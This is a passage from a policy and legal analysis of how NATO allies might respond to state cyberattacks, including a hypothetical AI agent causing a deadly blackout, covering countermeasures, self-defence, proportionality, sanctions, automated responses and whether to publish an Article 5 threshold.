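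The Commission's example of this plea is the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Few cyberattacks would leave a government with so little choice, since engineers can often disconnect the system under attack. A state also cannot rely on the plea if it contributed substantially to the emergency, which could rule it out for a government that had ignored warnings about its grid.

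### Two meanings of proportionality

Governments promise that any response will be "proportionate", but the word has one meaning for countermeasures and another for self-defence.

A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights affected. In 1989 Hungary abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, and three years later Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own side. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken their treaty, but still held the diversion unlawful because depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river was disproportionate to the breach.

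The United States rejected the Commission's version of this test in 2001. According to Schmitt and Watts, the United States argued that a state should judge a countermeasure by what would bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, which may require more harm than the original injury caused. Japan objected that the Commission's limit would leave weak states unable to influence powerful ones. Both objections had merit, since a large country can easily ignore a loss equal to the one it inflicted. But the American test would allow harsher treatment of a state simply because it was stubborn, and two governments that each believed themselves the victim could keep escalating.

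Force in self-defence is proportionate if it does no more than is needed to end or repel the armed attack. The defender may therefore cause more damage than it suffered if nothing less would work, but must cause less, or use no force at all, if a smaller step would be enough. The harm suffered is still relevant. In the Oil Platforms case, the judges found that a large American operation against Iranian ships and platforms was a disproportionate response to the mining of one American warship, which had neither sunk nor lost any crew.

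Neither test requires a state to respond in kind. ComplexDiscovery reports that the allies agree a state may respond to a cyber operation by non-cyber means. The Czech government also holds that a lack of physical damage does not rule out countermeasures.

### A three-day blackout, before and after the agent stops

Suppose the allies have proved that state A's intelligence service sent the AI agent that caused the three-day January blackout, which killed sixty people. On the third day, the agent is still active. Whenever engineers close the circuit breakers, it opens them again on instructions from a server in A.

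The victim's cyber team could break into the server and disconnect the agent. Most allies hold that this would normally violate A's sovereignty, but here it would be a lawful countermeasure. The loss of one server is small compared with sixty deaths, and the team could lock A's operators out without wiping their data. Lawyers have debated whether a countermeasure may end the wrong directly or only pressure the other state to end it. The Chatham House paper argues that direct action is allowed because it achieves the same result.

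Blacking out A for three days would be unlawful as a countermeasure, even though it would match the injury almost exactly. People in A would probably die, so the operation would amount to force and violate fundamental rights. It would also leave the agent running. Withholding money owed to A's government would be much easier to justify, though it is nothing like a blackout.

Most allied lawyers would probably classify the attack as an armed attack, so force would be lawful if nothing milder could end it. If the cyber team can disconnect the agent, or engineers can run the grid by hand, a missile strike is unnecessary and therefore unlawful, however many people have died. If A controls the agent from a military site that hackers cannot reach, and engineers cannot shut the agent out, a strike on that site could be lawful even if it did more damage than the blackout did. Bombing A's airfields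 would be much harder to justify, because the agent does not depend on them.

The answers change once the agent has stopped.

| Response | While the agent is active | Once the attack is over |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help, public blame, retorsion | Lawful | Lawful |
| Disconnecting the agent through A's server | Lawful as a countermeasure, without notice if the case is urgent | No longer serves a lawful purpose |
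| Withholding payments owed to A | Lawful, to make A stop | Lawful, to make A pay compensation, after a demand, notice and an offer to negotiate |
| Force | Lawful if nothing milder would end the attack | Unlawful, unless another armed attack is under way or, on some allies' view, imminent |

Force loses its justification first, because there is no attack left to repel, and a strike to punish A would be an unlawful reprisal. Countermeasures can continue because A still owes compensation for the deaths and damage. The victim would have to suspend them if A submitted the dispute in good faith to a court that could bind both sides. Some allies might want to stop sooner. Denmark, for example, holds that countermeasures may aim at reparation, but also that a state may take them only while the illegal acts continue.

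The allies would first have to agree on whether the attack was over. If A had withdrawn the agent and handed over its records, the attack would fairly clearly be over. If engineers had removed the agent but A was still trying to send it back in, the victim could reasonably treat the attack as continuing. A general suspicion that A might try again next winter would not justify treating it as continuing.

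### Whether allies may take countermeasures for the victim

The UN Charter lets allies use force to defend a state that has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. It is much less clear whether they may take countermeasures on behalf of a state that has suffered something short of an armed attack. The question matters most to small countries, which may lack the means to respond effectively themselves.

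Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued in May 2019 that states "which are not directly injured" should be able to take countermeasures in support of the victim when diplomacy is insufficient and force is unlawful. Four months later, the French armed forces ministry took the opposite position, that collective countermeasures "are not authorised". Delerue found that 11 of the 33 states with published positions had addressed the question by June 2025.

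| State | Position on countermeasures by uninjured states |
|---|---|
| Estonia (2019, 2021) | Argued for them in 2019; in 2021 described countermeasures as "either individual or collective" |
| France (2019) | Not permitted |
| New Zealand (2020) | Open to them in limited circumstances, if the victim asks |
| Canada (2022) | Not enough state practice or legal belief to conclude that they are permitted |
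| United Kingdom (2022) | States can consider how the law accommodates, or could accommodate, a victim's request |
| Poland (2022) | Permitted in the general interest, particularly against grave wrongs such as aggression |
| Denmark (2023) | Unsettled; possible in some cases where the wrong concerns all states and the victim asks |
| Ireland (2023) | Permitted in limited circumstances |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Permitted if the wrong concerns all states or the victim asks |
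| Austria (2024) | Permitted if the wrong concerns all states, which a cyber operation rarely would |
| Colombia (2025) | Permitted if the wrong concerns all states |

Some supporters rely on the victim's request, as with collective self-defence. Others rely on the kind of rule broken, because states owe certain duties, such as refraining from aggression and genocide, to every other state. If a foreign state hacks an ally and steals its tax records, the ally can ask for help, but the theft probably breaches no duty owed to every state. If a cyberattack causes a blackout grave enough to count as a use of force, Poland could argue that any state may take countermeasures.

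The Tallinn Manual supports France's position. Under Rule 24, "only an injured State may engage in countermeasures", though this was only the majority view. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified countermeasures by El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica, but not by the United States. This is weaker support than it appears, because the American action had involved force, which is not allowed in countermeasures. Delerue also cites the view of James Crawford, who led the Commission's later work on the subject, that the judges might have decided differently if the victim states had asked for help.

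The best argument for the Estonian view is that states are unequal in power. Schmitt and Watts point out that a small country acting alone may be unable to put enough pressure on a powerful one. Schmitt rejected collective countermeasures in 2014 but changed his mind as the threats grew and after he talked to government officials. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) note that the French and Canadian objections come from technologically advanced states, which need such help less. Delerue adds that a victim with no other way to get allies' help may be tempted to call a lesser operation an armed attack.

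Opponents of countermeasures by uninjured states fear that powerful states would use a small country's complaint as an excuse to coerce rivals. When the Commission was drafting its articles, Israel argued that such countermeasures would create a parallel system without the balance of existing ones. Proportionality is also harder to judge when more states take part. If ten allies each impose a commensurate measure, the total may be far greater than the injury.

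Estonia has the better policy argument, but France and Canada are closer to current law. Dias finds no legal basis for an ally to take countermeasures merely because the victim agrees. She finds growing support for countermeasures in the general interest but considers the evidence still insufficient. Delerue also sees no generally accepted approach, and most of the 11 states are European.

The allies can avoid much of the dispute by helping the victim act for itself. Jackson and Paddeu's *The Countermeasures of Others* distinguishes such aid from "proxy countermeasures", in which one state acts on another's behalf. Suppose American officers know how to enter the server that controls an attack on Estonia. France would object if they disabled it themselves, but if they give Estonia the access details and Estonian officers disable it, the countermeasure is Estonia's. Canada accepts such help,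 provided the injured state makes the decisions. The helper must still respect its own obligations to the state targeted by the countermeasure, and it may share responsibility if it knows that the victim's action will be unlawful.

### The joint response of 13 July 2026

In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a victim of cyber operations asks its allies to blame the attacker publicly, impose travel bans and asset freezes, and take collective countermeasures. On 13 July 2026, the EU and Britain took the first two steps in response to Russian operations, including the attack on Poland's energy sites.

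The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, including intelligence officers, criminals and companies, in its largest set of cyber sanctions so far. *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, 2026) reports that eight of the people were added under the EU's rules on cyberattacks. The ninth was probably listed under separate rules on Russia's destabilising activities. *EU Imposes Sanctions on Russia for Cyber-Attacks and Destabilizing Activities* (Zagaris, 2026) reports that the targets included Media Land, a company that rents out servers, and its owner, Alexander Volosovik.

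Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations the same day. The list covers more than cyberattacks, since ten of the 24 worked for Rybar, a media company that Britain accuses of spreading false stories about Ukraine and interfering in elections. Others had links to Lumma Stealer, password-stealing malware that Russia had used for spying. Britain blamed the FSB for the attack on Poland, but the three senior officers it singled out belonged to the GRU.

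Eunews' *EU sanctions against Russia over malicious cyber activities* (2026) lists the nine countries Russia had targeted: France, Germany, Poland, Cyprus, the Netherlands, Austria, Slovakia, Romania and Finland. Seven of them belong to NATO. The North Atlantic Council issued its condemnation soon after the EU and British announcements, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026). The Council called on Russia to stop but imposed no measures itself.

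The sanctions were probably retorsion. Delerue writes that lawyers often see EU cyber sanctions this way, and France's position supports that reading. France considers collective countermeasures unlawful, yet it approved the sanctions, which required unanimity among the 27 EU members, 18 of which were not among the named victims. Retorsion can be a response to an unlawful act, so this reading is consistent with the Polish government's description of the sanctions as a reaction to violations of international law. The legal basis may be less clear if the EU turns to heavier measures. The Chatham House paper cites research in which EU diplomats concluded that the sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine were countermeasures in the general interest.

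If the July measures are treated as retorsion, the delay of more than six months after the attack on Poland did not matter legally.

Whether the sanctions worked is unknown. The EEAS announcement says they raise the costs of Russia's behaviour, but neither the EU nor Britain is known to have published evidence that Russian attacks have since declined or that the people listed have lost much. Intelligence officers may have no savings in Europe or plans to visit. Sanctions on a server company could do more, because they forbid European suppliers to deal with it. But the United States, Britain and Australia had already sanctioned Media Land in November 2025, and eight months later the EU still thought it worth targeting. The AI-enabled attacks of the autumn do not show that the sanctions failed either, since no government has publicly blamed Russia for them.

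### Cyber capabilities that members lend to NATO

The allies would have to use national teams to disable an attacker's systems together. At the 2018 Brussels summit, NATO leaders announced a way to use "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies" in the alliance's operations.

A NATO commander who wants an enemy radar to go dark for an hour asks allies for that effect, not for a particular piece of malware. An ally with access to the radar's network can offer to produce it. Its own operators do the work under national command and need not tell the other allies which software flaw they used. This secrecy makes governments more willing to help, because a flaw is useless once the enemy learns of it and fixes it. But NATO's planners cannot inspect the tool, and they cannot count on its use because the ally may refuse.

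In its July 2026 statement, reprinted by HSToday, the Council said it had strengthened the framework for using cyber effects in NATO's "operations, missions and activities". The 2018 announcement mentioned only operations and missions. The broader wording might allow more use of cyber effects in peacetime, but the Council did not explain the wording.

Lending a capability to NATO does not make its use lawful. After an armed attack, an ally may disable the attacker's systems at the victim's request. After a wrongful act short of an armed attack, an uninjured ally that disabled those systems would be taking a collective countermeasure, and France or Canada could object in the Council. The ally could instead second its team to the victim, another form of cooperation that Jackson and Paddeu identify. If the team truly acted under the victim's authority, its operation would count as the victim's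 own. But the ally would have to give up the national control it keeps under the NATO arrangement. Delerue also finds that governments have said almost nothing about this option.

### Automated responses and systems in third states

AI agents can attack faster than officials can meet to decide on a response, so governments may be tempted to let software respond. Software that isolates an infected computer on the defender's own network raises few problems under the rules on countermeasures, but software that automatically disables the computer an attack seems to come from could easily hit the wrong country.

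An automatic response to the attack on Poland might have disabled the server of the children's programming school in Vladivostok and left the hackers free to use another server. If the school had been in Finland, one ally's response would have damaged a computer in another allied country.

A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state responsible for the original wrong. The Chatham House paper distinguishes a third country's interests from its rights. If sanctions on Russia cost a Turkish exporter some business, they harm Turkey's interests but normally not its rights. In most allies' view, breaking into a server in Turkey and disabling it would violate Turkey's sovereignty. A government might avoid responsibility for a remote and unforeseeable side effect, but attackers use hijacked computers so often that it could hardly call damage to a third country's server unforeseeable.

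Speed makes the legal conditions harder to meet. Finland has observed that investigators may identify the attacker only after an operation has ended, whereas countermeasures work best while it continues. The Chatham House paper acknowledges this concern but concludes that attribution must still come first. A program that responds within seconds may have little more than an internet address to identify the attacker. The plea of necessity does not require attribution, but someone would have to judge whether there was another way to stop the harm and whether the targeted server had other uses, such as storing a hospital's patient records.

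Preparing an instant response can itself be unlawful. To strike within seconds, a defender might need to plant dormant code in a possible enemy's network months earlier. Austria's position, reproduced by CCDCOE, is that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting such "logic bombs" before the other state has committed a wrongful act.

Brazil warns that attackers can disguise themselves to provoke responses against innocent parties, and that the speed of cyber operations creates a high risk of escalation. Automation would increase both dangers. If one country's software mistakenly disabled a server in a third state, that state's software might classify this as an attack and strike back before anyone in either government knew about the mistake.

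The allies could let software act alone inside their own networks and require a person to approve any action that reaches a computer outside them. The software could still save time by tracing the server's owner, checking what else runs on it and drafting the notice to the host government. Waiting for approval would sometimes allow more damage, but an instant strike on the server might achieve little, because an AI agent already inside a grid's control network may continue without it and engineers would still have to remove the agent.

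## Whether to make the threshold public

Allied governments have published a good deal about how the law applies to cyberattacks, but NATO has never announced how much harm would trigger a collective response. This ambiguity is deliberate policy, and it also covers what the allies would do if an attacker crossed the threshold.

At a conference in Paris in May 2018, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said people often asked him what sort of cyberattack would trigger Article 5, and his answer was "we will see". In the speech, which NATO has published, he argued that the level of attack that would provoke a response "must remain purposefully vague", and so must the response, which could range from sanctions to conventional forces. His successor, Mark Rutte, has kept to this position. According to BlackSeaNews' *Рютте відмовився відповісти, чи буде активовано статтю 5*, someone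 at a public event in the United States asked him in September 2026 how Article 5 would apply to a hybrid attack. Rutte replied that NATO would never tell anyone exactly when Article 5 applies, because it did not want to give its adversaries more information.

### Why NATO says so little

Stoltenberg's main reason, given in a Financial Times article two months after the Paris speech, was that a known threshold would risk "inviting attacks at a level immediately below" it (reposted by Strategic Study India, 2018). If NATO announced that a blackout in a million homes would trigger Article 5, a hostile government could black out 900,000 and expect to escape a collective response.

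The political scientists Altman and Miller describe a similar problem with threats against countries that seek nuclear weapons. A government can draw its red line at enriching uranium, at building a weapon or at testing one. Whichever it chooses, the other country can find ways to advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

A published threshold would also commit the allies before they knew the circumstances. In August 2012 President Barack Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. A year later Syrian forces killed many civilians with nerve gas, and Obama accepted a deal to remove the country's declared stockpile instead of ordering air strikes. The deal may have been the better choice, but his critics have argued ever since that it damaged American credibility. If an attack crossed a threshold that NATO had published, the allies would face the same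 criticism for any restraint, even if they were unsure who was responsible or feared nuclear war.

Uncertainty may also make attackers more careful. In *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, a note for the CCDCOE, Prucková argues that an adversary who cannot tell an everyday cyberattack from one that would count as an armed attack may hold back from a large one. She adds that NATO has acknowledged that attacks like those on Estonia in 2007 could lead to Article 5 being invoked today. That acknowledgement might worry a cautious attacker, but one who had read the allies' legal positions could reasonably ignore it.

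A policy can be ambiguous about only some attacks. *Refining MAIM*, a paper on deterrence from the AI research institute MIRI, points out that American policy on defending Taiwan is also deliberately ambiguous, yet has an implicit red line at a large-scale military attack. NATO's position is similar, since most governments would probably expect the allies to treat a cyberattack that killed thousands of people as an armed attack. The ambiguity matters mainly for attacks that cause long outages, economic damage or a small number of deaths.

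### Why critics want a clearer line

Attackers may take a vague threshold as a sign that allies won't respond. CEPA asks whether NATO would consider its threshold met if an adversary deliberately cut every energy cable to one member. It warns that without a clear position, adversaries may believe they can act "without consequence". Some allied leaders have given adversaries reason to doubt that the alliance would respond. BlackSeaNews reports that Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, did not want his country drawn into a military conflict because of "some Article 5".

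The allies may also discover during a crisis that they disagree about the threshold. Outsiders can't distinguish an alliance that keeps its threshold secret from one that has never agreed on one. NATO probably has not agreed on a threshold, judging by Sorin Ducaru's 2014 remarks in Breaking Defense. A similar disagreement surfaced in December 2026, when the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that a country under attack could defend itself against a Russian missile while the missile was still over Ukraine. Rutte then told reporters that the allies had no consensus on intercepting missiles there (Teige, 2026, *Rubio and Rutte's Unsettled Red Line*).

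Allies would still argue about whether an attack had crossed a published threshold. During the Cold War, American officials could not agree on whether Soviet weapons had crossed a line that threatened US security, because they had different theories of what kept the country safe (Lebovic 2016, *Red Lines and Green Lights*). Allies could similarly disagree about whether the deaths in a blackout were due to the attackers or to hospitals that had run out of fuel.

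Either side may also miscalculate. An attacker might consider a ten-day outage safe and then face a military response. The allies might mistake a stray drone or a test for the start of an attack. In September 2026, Italian fighter jets on a NATO mission shot down a drone carrying explosives after it entered Lithuania from Belarus. Lithuanian officials later judged that it had most likely been meant for Ukraine. SAGE International Australia's *Where Does Article 5 Begin?* (2026) argues that an incident of this kind getting out of control is a greater danger than a deliberate Russian decision to start a general war. The brief accepts that Article 5 needs to be flexible, but argues that adversaries can exploit this flexibility.

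The record cannot prove whether a public threshold or an ambiguous one deters attacks better. Michaels (2025), in *Deterrence Warning Messages*, a guide written for NATO, notes that researchers can study warnings that failed but find it "next to impossible" to identify ones that worked. No ally has suffered a lethal cyberattack since 2014, as supporters of ambiguity would expect, but the same would be true if no state had wanted to carry one out.

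### A model of known and unknown thresholds

A simple model shows when publishing the threshold would restrain an attacker more than keeping it secret. Suppose the attacker can choose any level of harm, *s*, from 0 to 10, and gains *s* from it. If the harm reaches the allies' threshold, they respond, and the attacker loses *C*.

Suppose NATO announces a threshold of 6. The attacker can stop just below it and gain almost 6 without a penalty. If it crosses the threshold, the penalty is *C* however much harm it does, so it would do best to go to 10, which leaves it with 10 − *C*. That is less than 6 if *C* is more than 4, in which case the attacker stops just below the threshold.

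If NATO instead keeps silent, the attacker has to guess. Suppose it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10. The average is still 6, so the allies are no stricter or more lenient than before. Harm of 2 is safe. Above that, the chance of reaching the threshold is (*s* − 2)/8, and the attacker's expected gain is

*s* − *C*(*s* − 2)/8.

Each extra unit of harm is worth 1 to the attacker and adds *C*/8 to the expected penalty. If *C* is more than 8, the added penalty exceeds the gain, so the attacker stops at 2. If *C* is less than 8, the attacker goes to 10.

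| Cost of the response, *C* | Harm if the threshold is known to be 6 | Harm if the threshold could be anywhere from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | Just below 6 | 10 |
| 10 | Just below 6 | 2 |

A vague threshold therefore restrains the attacker more than a clear one when it expects a severe penalty, but less when the penalty is moderate. Stoltenberg's argument holds in the bottom row, where publishing the threshold would raise the harm from 2 to almost 6. CEPA's worry fits the middle row, where an attacker facing a vague threshold decides to risk a collective response.

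An attacker's doubts about allied unity can move it to a different row. Suppose a response would cost it 12, but it sees only a 60 per cent chance that the allies would agree to respond. The expected cost is then 0.6 × 12, or 7.2. Under the vague policy, an attacker that would have stopped at 2 without these doubts now goes to 10, while a known threshold would still keep it just below 6. If it put the chance of agreement at 30 per cent, the expected cost would be 3.6 and neither policy would stop it.

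*Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, a formal study from April 2026, compares coalition voting rules by how likely they are to produce justified and mistaken retaliation. NATO's unanimity rule makes rash retaliation less likely, but it also gives attackers a reason to expect none. Agreeing on a threshold in advance might make it harder for a reluctant government to refuse later, but that government could insist on a very high threshold as a condition of agreeing.

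The small model also assumes that the allies know who attacked them. Baliga and colleagues have modelled how doubt about the attacker's identity can weaken deterrence. The small model sets a single penalty for all attacks above the threshold, which is why an attacker that crosses it goes straight to 10. If the allies responded more severely to graver attacks, the attacker would have a reason to stop earlier. Real attackers also have specific aims, such as delaying a shipment of weapons, and may gain nothing from additional deaths.

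The model assumes that an attacker can choose the exact level of harm, which real attackers cannot do. Someone who aims just below a known threshold may cross it by accident, especially if an AI agent chooses the method and can spread to other networks. A careful attacker would leave a margin, and so might limit the harm to 4 or 5 if the published threshold were 6.

Repeated attacks weaken the case for vagueness, because the attacker learns something about where the threshold lies from every attack that goes unanswered. Suppose *C* is 10 and the attacker plans two attacks against the same unknown threshold. If it does harm of 2 both times, it gains 4. If it tries 3 first, there is a one in eight chance that the allies respond. If they don't respond, the attacker knows that 3 is safe and can do it again. If they do, it can go back to 2. Probing in this way raises its expected gain to about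 4.6.

SAGE International Australia describes a related process, "Threshold Conditioning", in which repeated small acts gradually get governments used to more risk. The allies can resist both processes by responding to attacks well below the Article 5 threshold. Rutte said in September that some of NATO's responses to hybrid attacks remain unpublished. A hidden response might deter the state that suffers it, but other potential attackers would see only an attack that had no apparent consequences.

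### Evidence from war games

War games give some idea of how leaders might behave, although few have compared a published threshold with a vague one. In games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, players acting as American leaders were mostly reluctant to launch cyberattacks before conventional fighting began, because they feared escalation. Yet when opponents used cyberattacks against them, they generally did not escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider, who analysed the games, found the same restraint that she and Sarah Kreps later found in their survey of the American public.

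If real governments would behave like those players, attackers should expect a light penalty. In the model, that means either a public threshold works better than a secret one or neither works. But the games are weak evidence for NATO's hardest cases. The players were defending one country rather than deciding whether to fight for another, and their restraint after the loss of a computer network does not show that governments would hold back after sixty deaths.

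In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions studied, which included threats. The few threats that worked came mostly from players that had already shown they would follow through. By contrast, one model's opponents escalated because they believed it would not respond aggressively.

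The result supports the critics' point that a threat nobody has ever carried out may not frighten anyone. But AI models may not reason as a president would, and the crises were nuclear, with far higher stakes than a blackout. The study also tested whether threats worked, not whether it helped to state their triggers in advance.

### Partial disclosure

NATO could name the targets it most wants to protect. President Joe Biden tried this in Geneva in June 2021, when he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack. Later attacks on such sectors in allied countries, including the attempted sabotage of Poland's energy sites, suggest that the list had limited influence on Russia's actions outside the United States.

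The allies could base a list of protected targets on existing UN norms. In July 2026 the EU told a UN meeting that hospitals, financial institutions and energy grids remained under attack, and recalled that UN norms advise states not to target the critical infrastructure of others (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)). A list is easy to understand, and it prevents an attacker from staying just below the threshold, as it could if the threshold were a number of deaths. But a short list would make attacks on everything else look permitted, while a long one would lack credibility because nobody expects a war over a brief intrusion into a bank. The allies could avoid promising force by saying only that attacks on these targets would bring a joint response.

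NATO could also publish its criteria without the threshold itself. It might state, for example, that it would count indirect deaths and the prolonged loss of essential services, but give no figures. In the model, this would narrow the range of possible thresholds. If the attacker knew only that the threshold was between 5 and 7, it would stop at 5 when the penalty, *C*, was more than 5, and go to 10 otherwise. Publishing criteria would therefore limit the harm to 5 at a penalty of 6, where complete vagueness fails. At a penalty of 10, however, it would allow harm of 5, while complete vagueness would allow only 2.

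Drafting the criteria would also help by making the allies argue about them before a crisis. But they might agree only on what the most cautious government accepts. Michaels observes that some warnings reflect "the lowest common denominator" of what is politically acceptable. If a common text mentioned only deaths and physical destruction, attackers could conclude that they can paralyse a country's banks without facing a collective response. France would then be worse off than with its own broader position.

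Private warnings can be much more specific than public ones. Suppose intelligence agencies found a foreign state's AI agent in an allied grid. An allied leader could tell that state's government exactly what the allies had found and what they would do if the power failed, without telling every other government where the threshold lay. Michaels distinguishes threats, which name consequences, from cautions, which only identify an act as unacceptable. NATO's public statements that a cyberattack "could" lead allies to invoke Article 5 are closer to cautions, but a private message could contain a threat.

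Keeping a warning private does not help if it is unclear. Michaels treats 1914 as a case in which ambiguous private warnings failed to deter, and he warns that when time is short, vague cautions are "almost certain to fail". If an AI agent can go from entering a network to opening circuit breakers within hours, the allies would need to have prepared a clear message, and agreed on who could send it, before they found the agent. Even then, they could not warn an attacker they had not identified.

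The European Union is considering a public trigger for consultation only. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed an Emergency Security Protocol, under which any member could summon all 27 governments over sabotage, cyberattacks or drone incursions. Martin (2026), in *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*, reports that she modelled it on NATO's Article 4 but did not explain what would happen once the governments had met, or whether it would change the rule that sanctions need unanimity. The same week, EU ambassadors failed to agree on a routine six-month renewal of sanctions on Russia and extended them for seven days instead.

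Publishing a trigger for talks is far less dangerous than publishing one for force. An attacker could do very little harm without crossing it, and the allies would be committed only to a meeting. Article 4 already lets any NATO member ask for a meeting whenever it feels threatened, so a published trigger, such as the discovery of an AI agent in a grid's control network, would mainly remove hesitation about whether an incident was serious enough to call one.

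However, a meeting alone does little to deter attackers, and a series of meetings that led to nothing could convince them that the allies were unwilling to act. EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026), a commentary from the EU's foreign policy research institute, argues that the proposal's value would depend on advance planning, a shared assessment of the threat and graduated responses. The EU already has many tools, including sanctions and rapid response teams, and according to the commentary the challenge is to use them together.

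### The allies' own operations

Other states could apply any threshold the allies published to the allies themselves. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially damaging malware in Russia's power grid, though President Donald Trump denied it. If NATO declared that planting such code was an armed attack, Russia could cite the declaration to claim a right of self-defence.

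AI makes the problem more immediate. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. One person close to the matter reportedly said the model would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers were assisting active operations.

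Xiao Xinguang, of the Chinese security company Antiy, told the newspaper that Western countries wanted to keep their ability to launch AI attacks while denying others the means to deter them. He wasn't speaking for the Chinese government or a neutral body, and he was responding to a British report that named China as a threat. But he would have a fair complaint if the allies applied a stricter rule to Chinese AI agents than to their own.

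The allies can test a proposed threshold by asking whether they would accept it if an adversary applied it to them. A rule that treated any AI agent in a control network as an armed attack would probably fail this test, since allied intelligence services may want to use such agents themselves. A rule based on deaths and the long loss of essential services would be easier to accept, because it would leave espionage below the threshold for both sides. It would still constrain the allies, because their agents could also spread from a military network to a hospital.

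### Russian and Chinese objections

Russia and China have resisted the wider idea that a cyberattack can give a state the right of self-defence. In 2017, UN talks among experts from 25 countries broke down partly over whether their report should affirm this right. Cuba objected most openly, arguing that treating a cyberattack as an armed attack would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Russia's envoy, Andrey Krutskikh, afterwards accused Western governments of seeking rules that would justify retaliation for alleged cyberattacks. In a 2019 submission to later UN talks, China urged states to be prudent about applying the law on the use of force to cyberspace, and said cyber war should not be recognised as lawful under any circumstances.

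Their concern about proof has some merit. Investigators disagreed over which Russian service had attacked Poland, and in other cases a powerful state might act on a mistaken accusation that nobody else could check. The objection also serves both countries' interests, since allied governments have blamed them for many cyberattacks. Both have accepted in UN reports that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace, and the Charter does not make the right of self-defence depend on the weapon used.

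Publishing criteria would answer part of the Russian and Chinese complaint by limiting what the allies could later call an armed attack. It would do little to ease the fear of false accusations unless the allies also explained what evidence they would require. Saying nothing about the threshold makes it easier for Russia and China to argue that NATO would decide by power alone.
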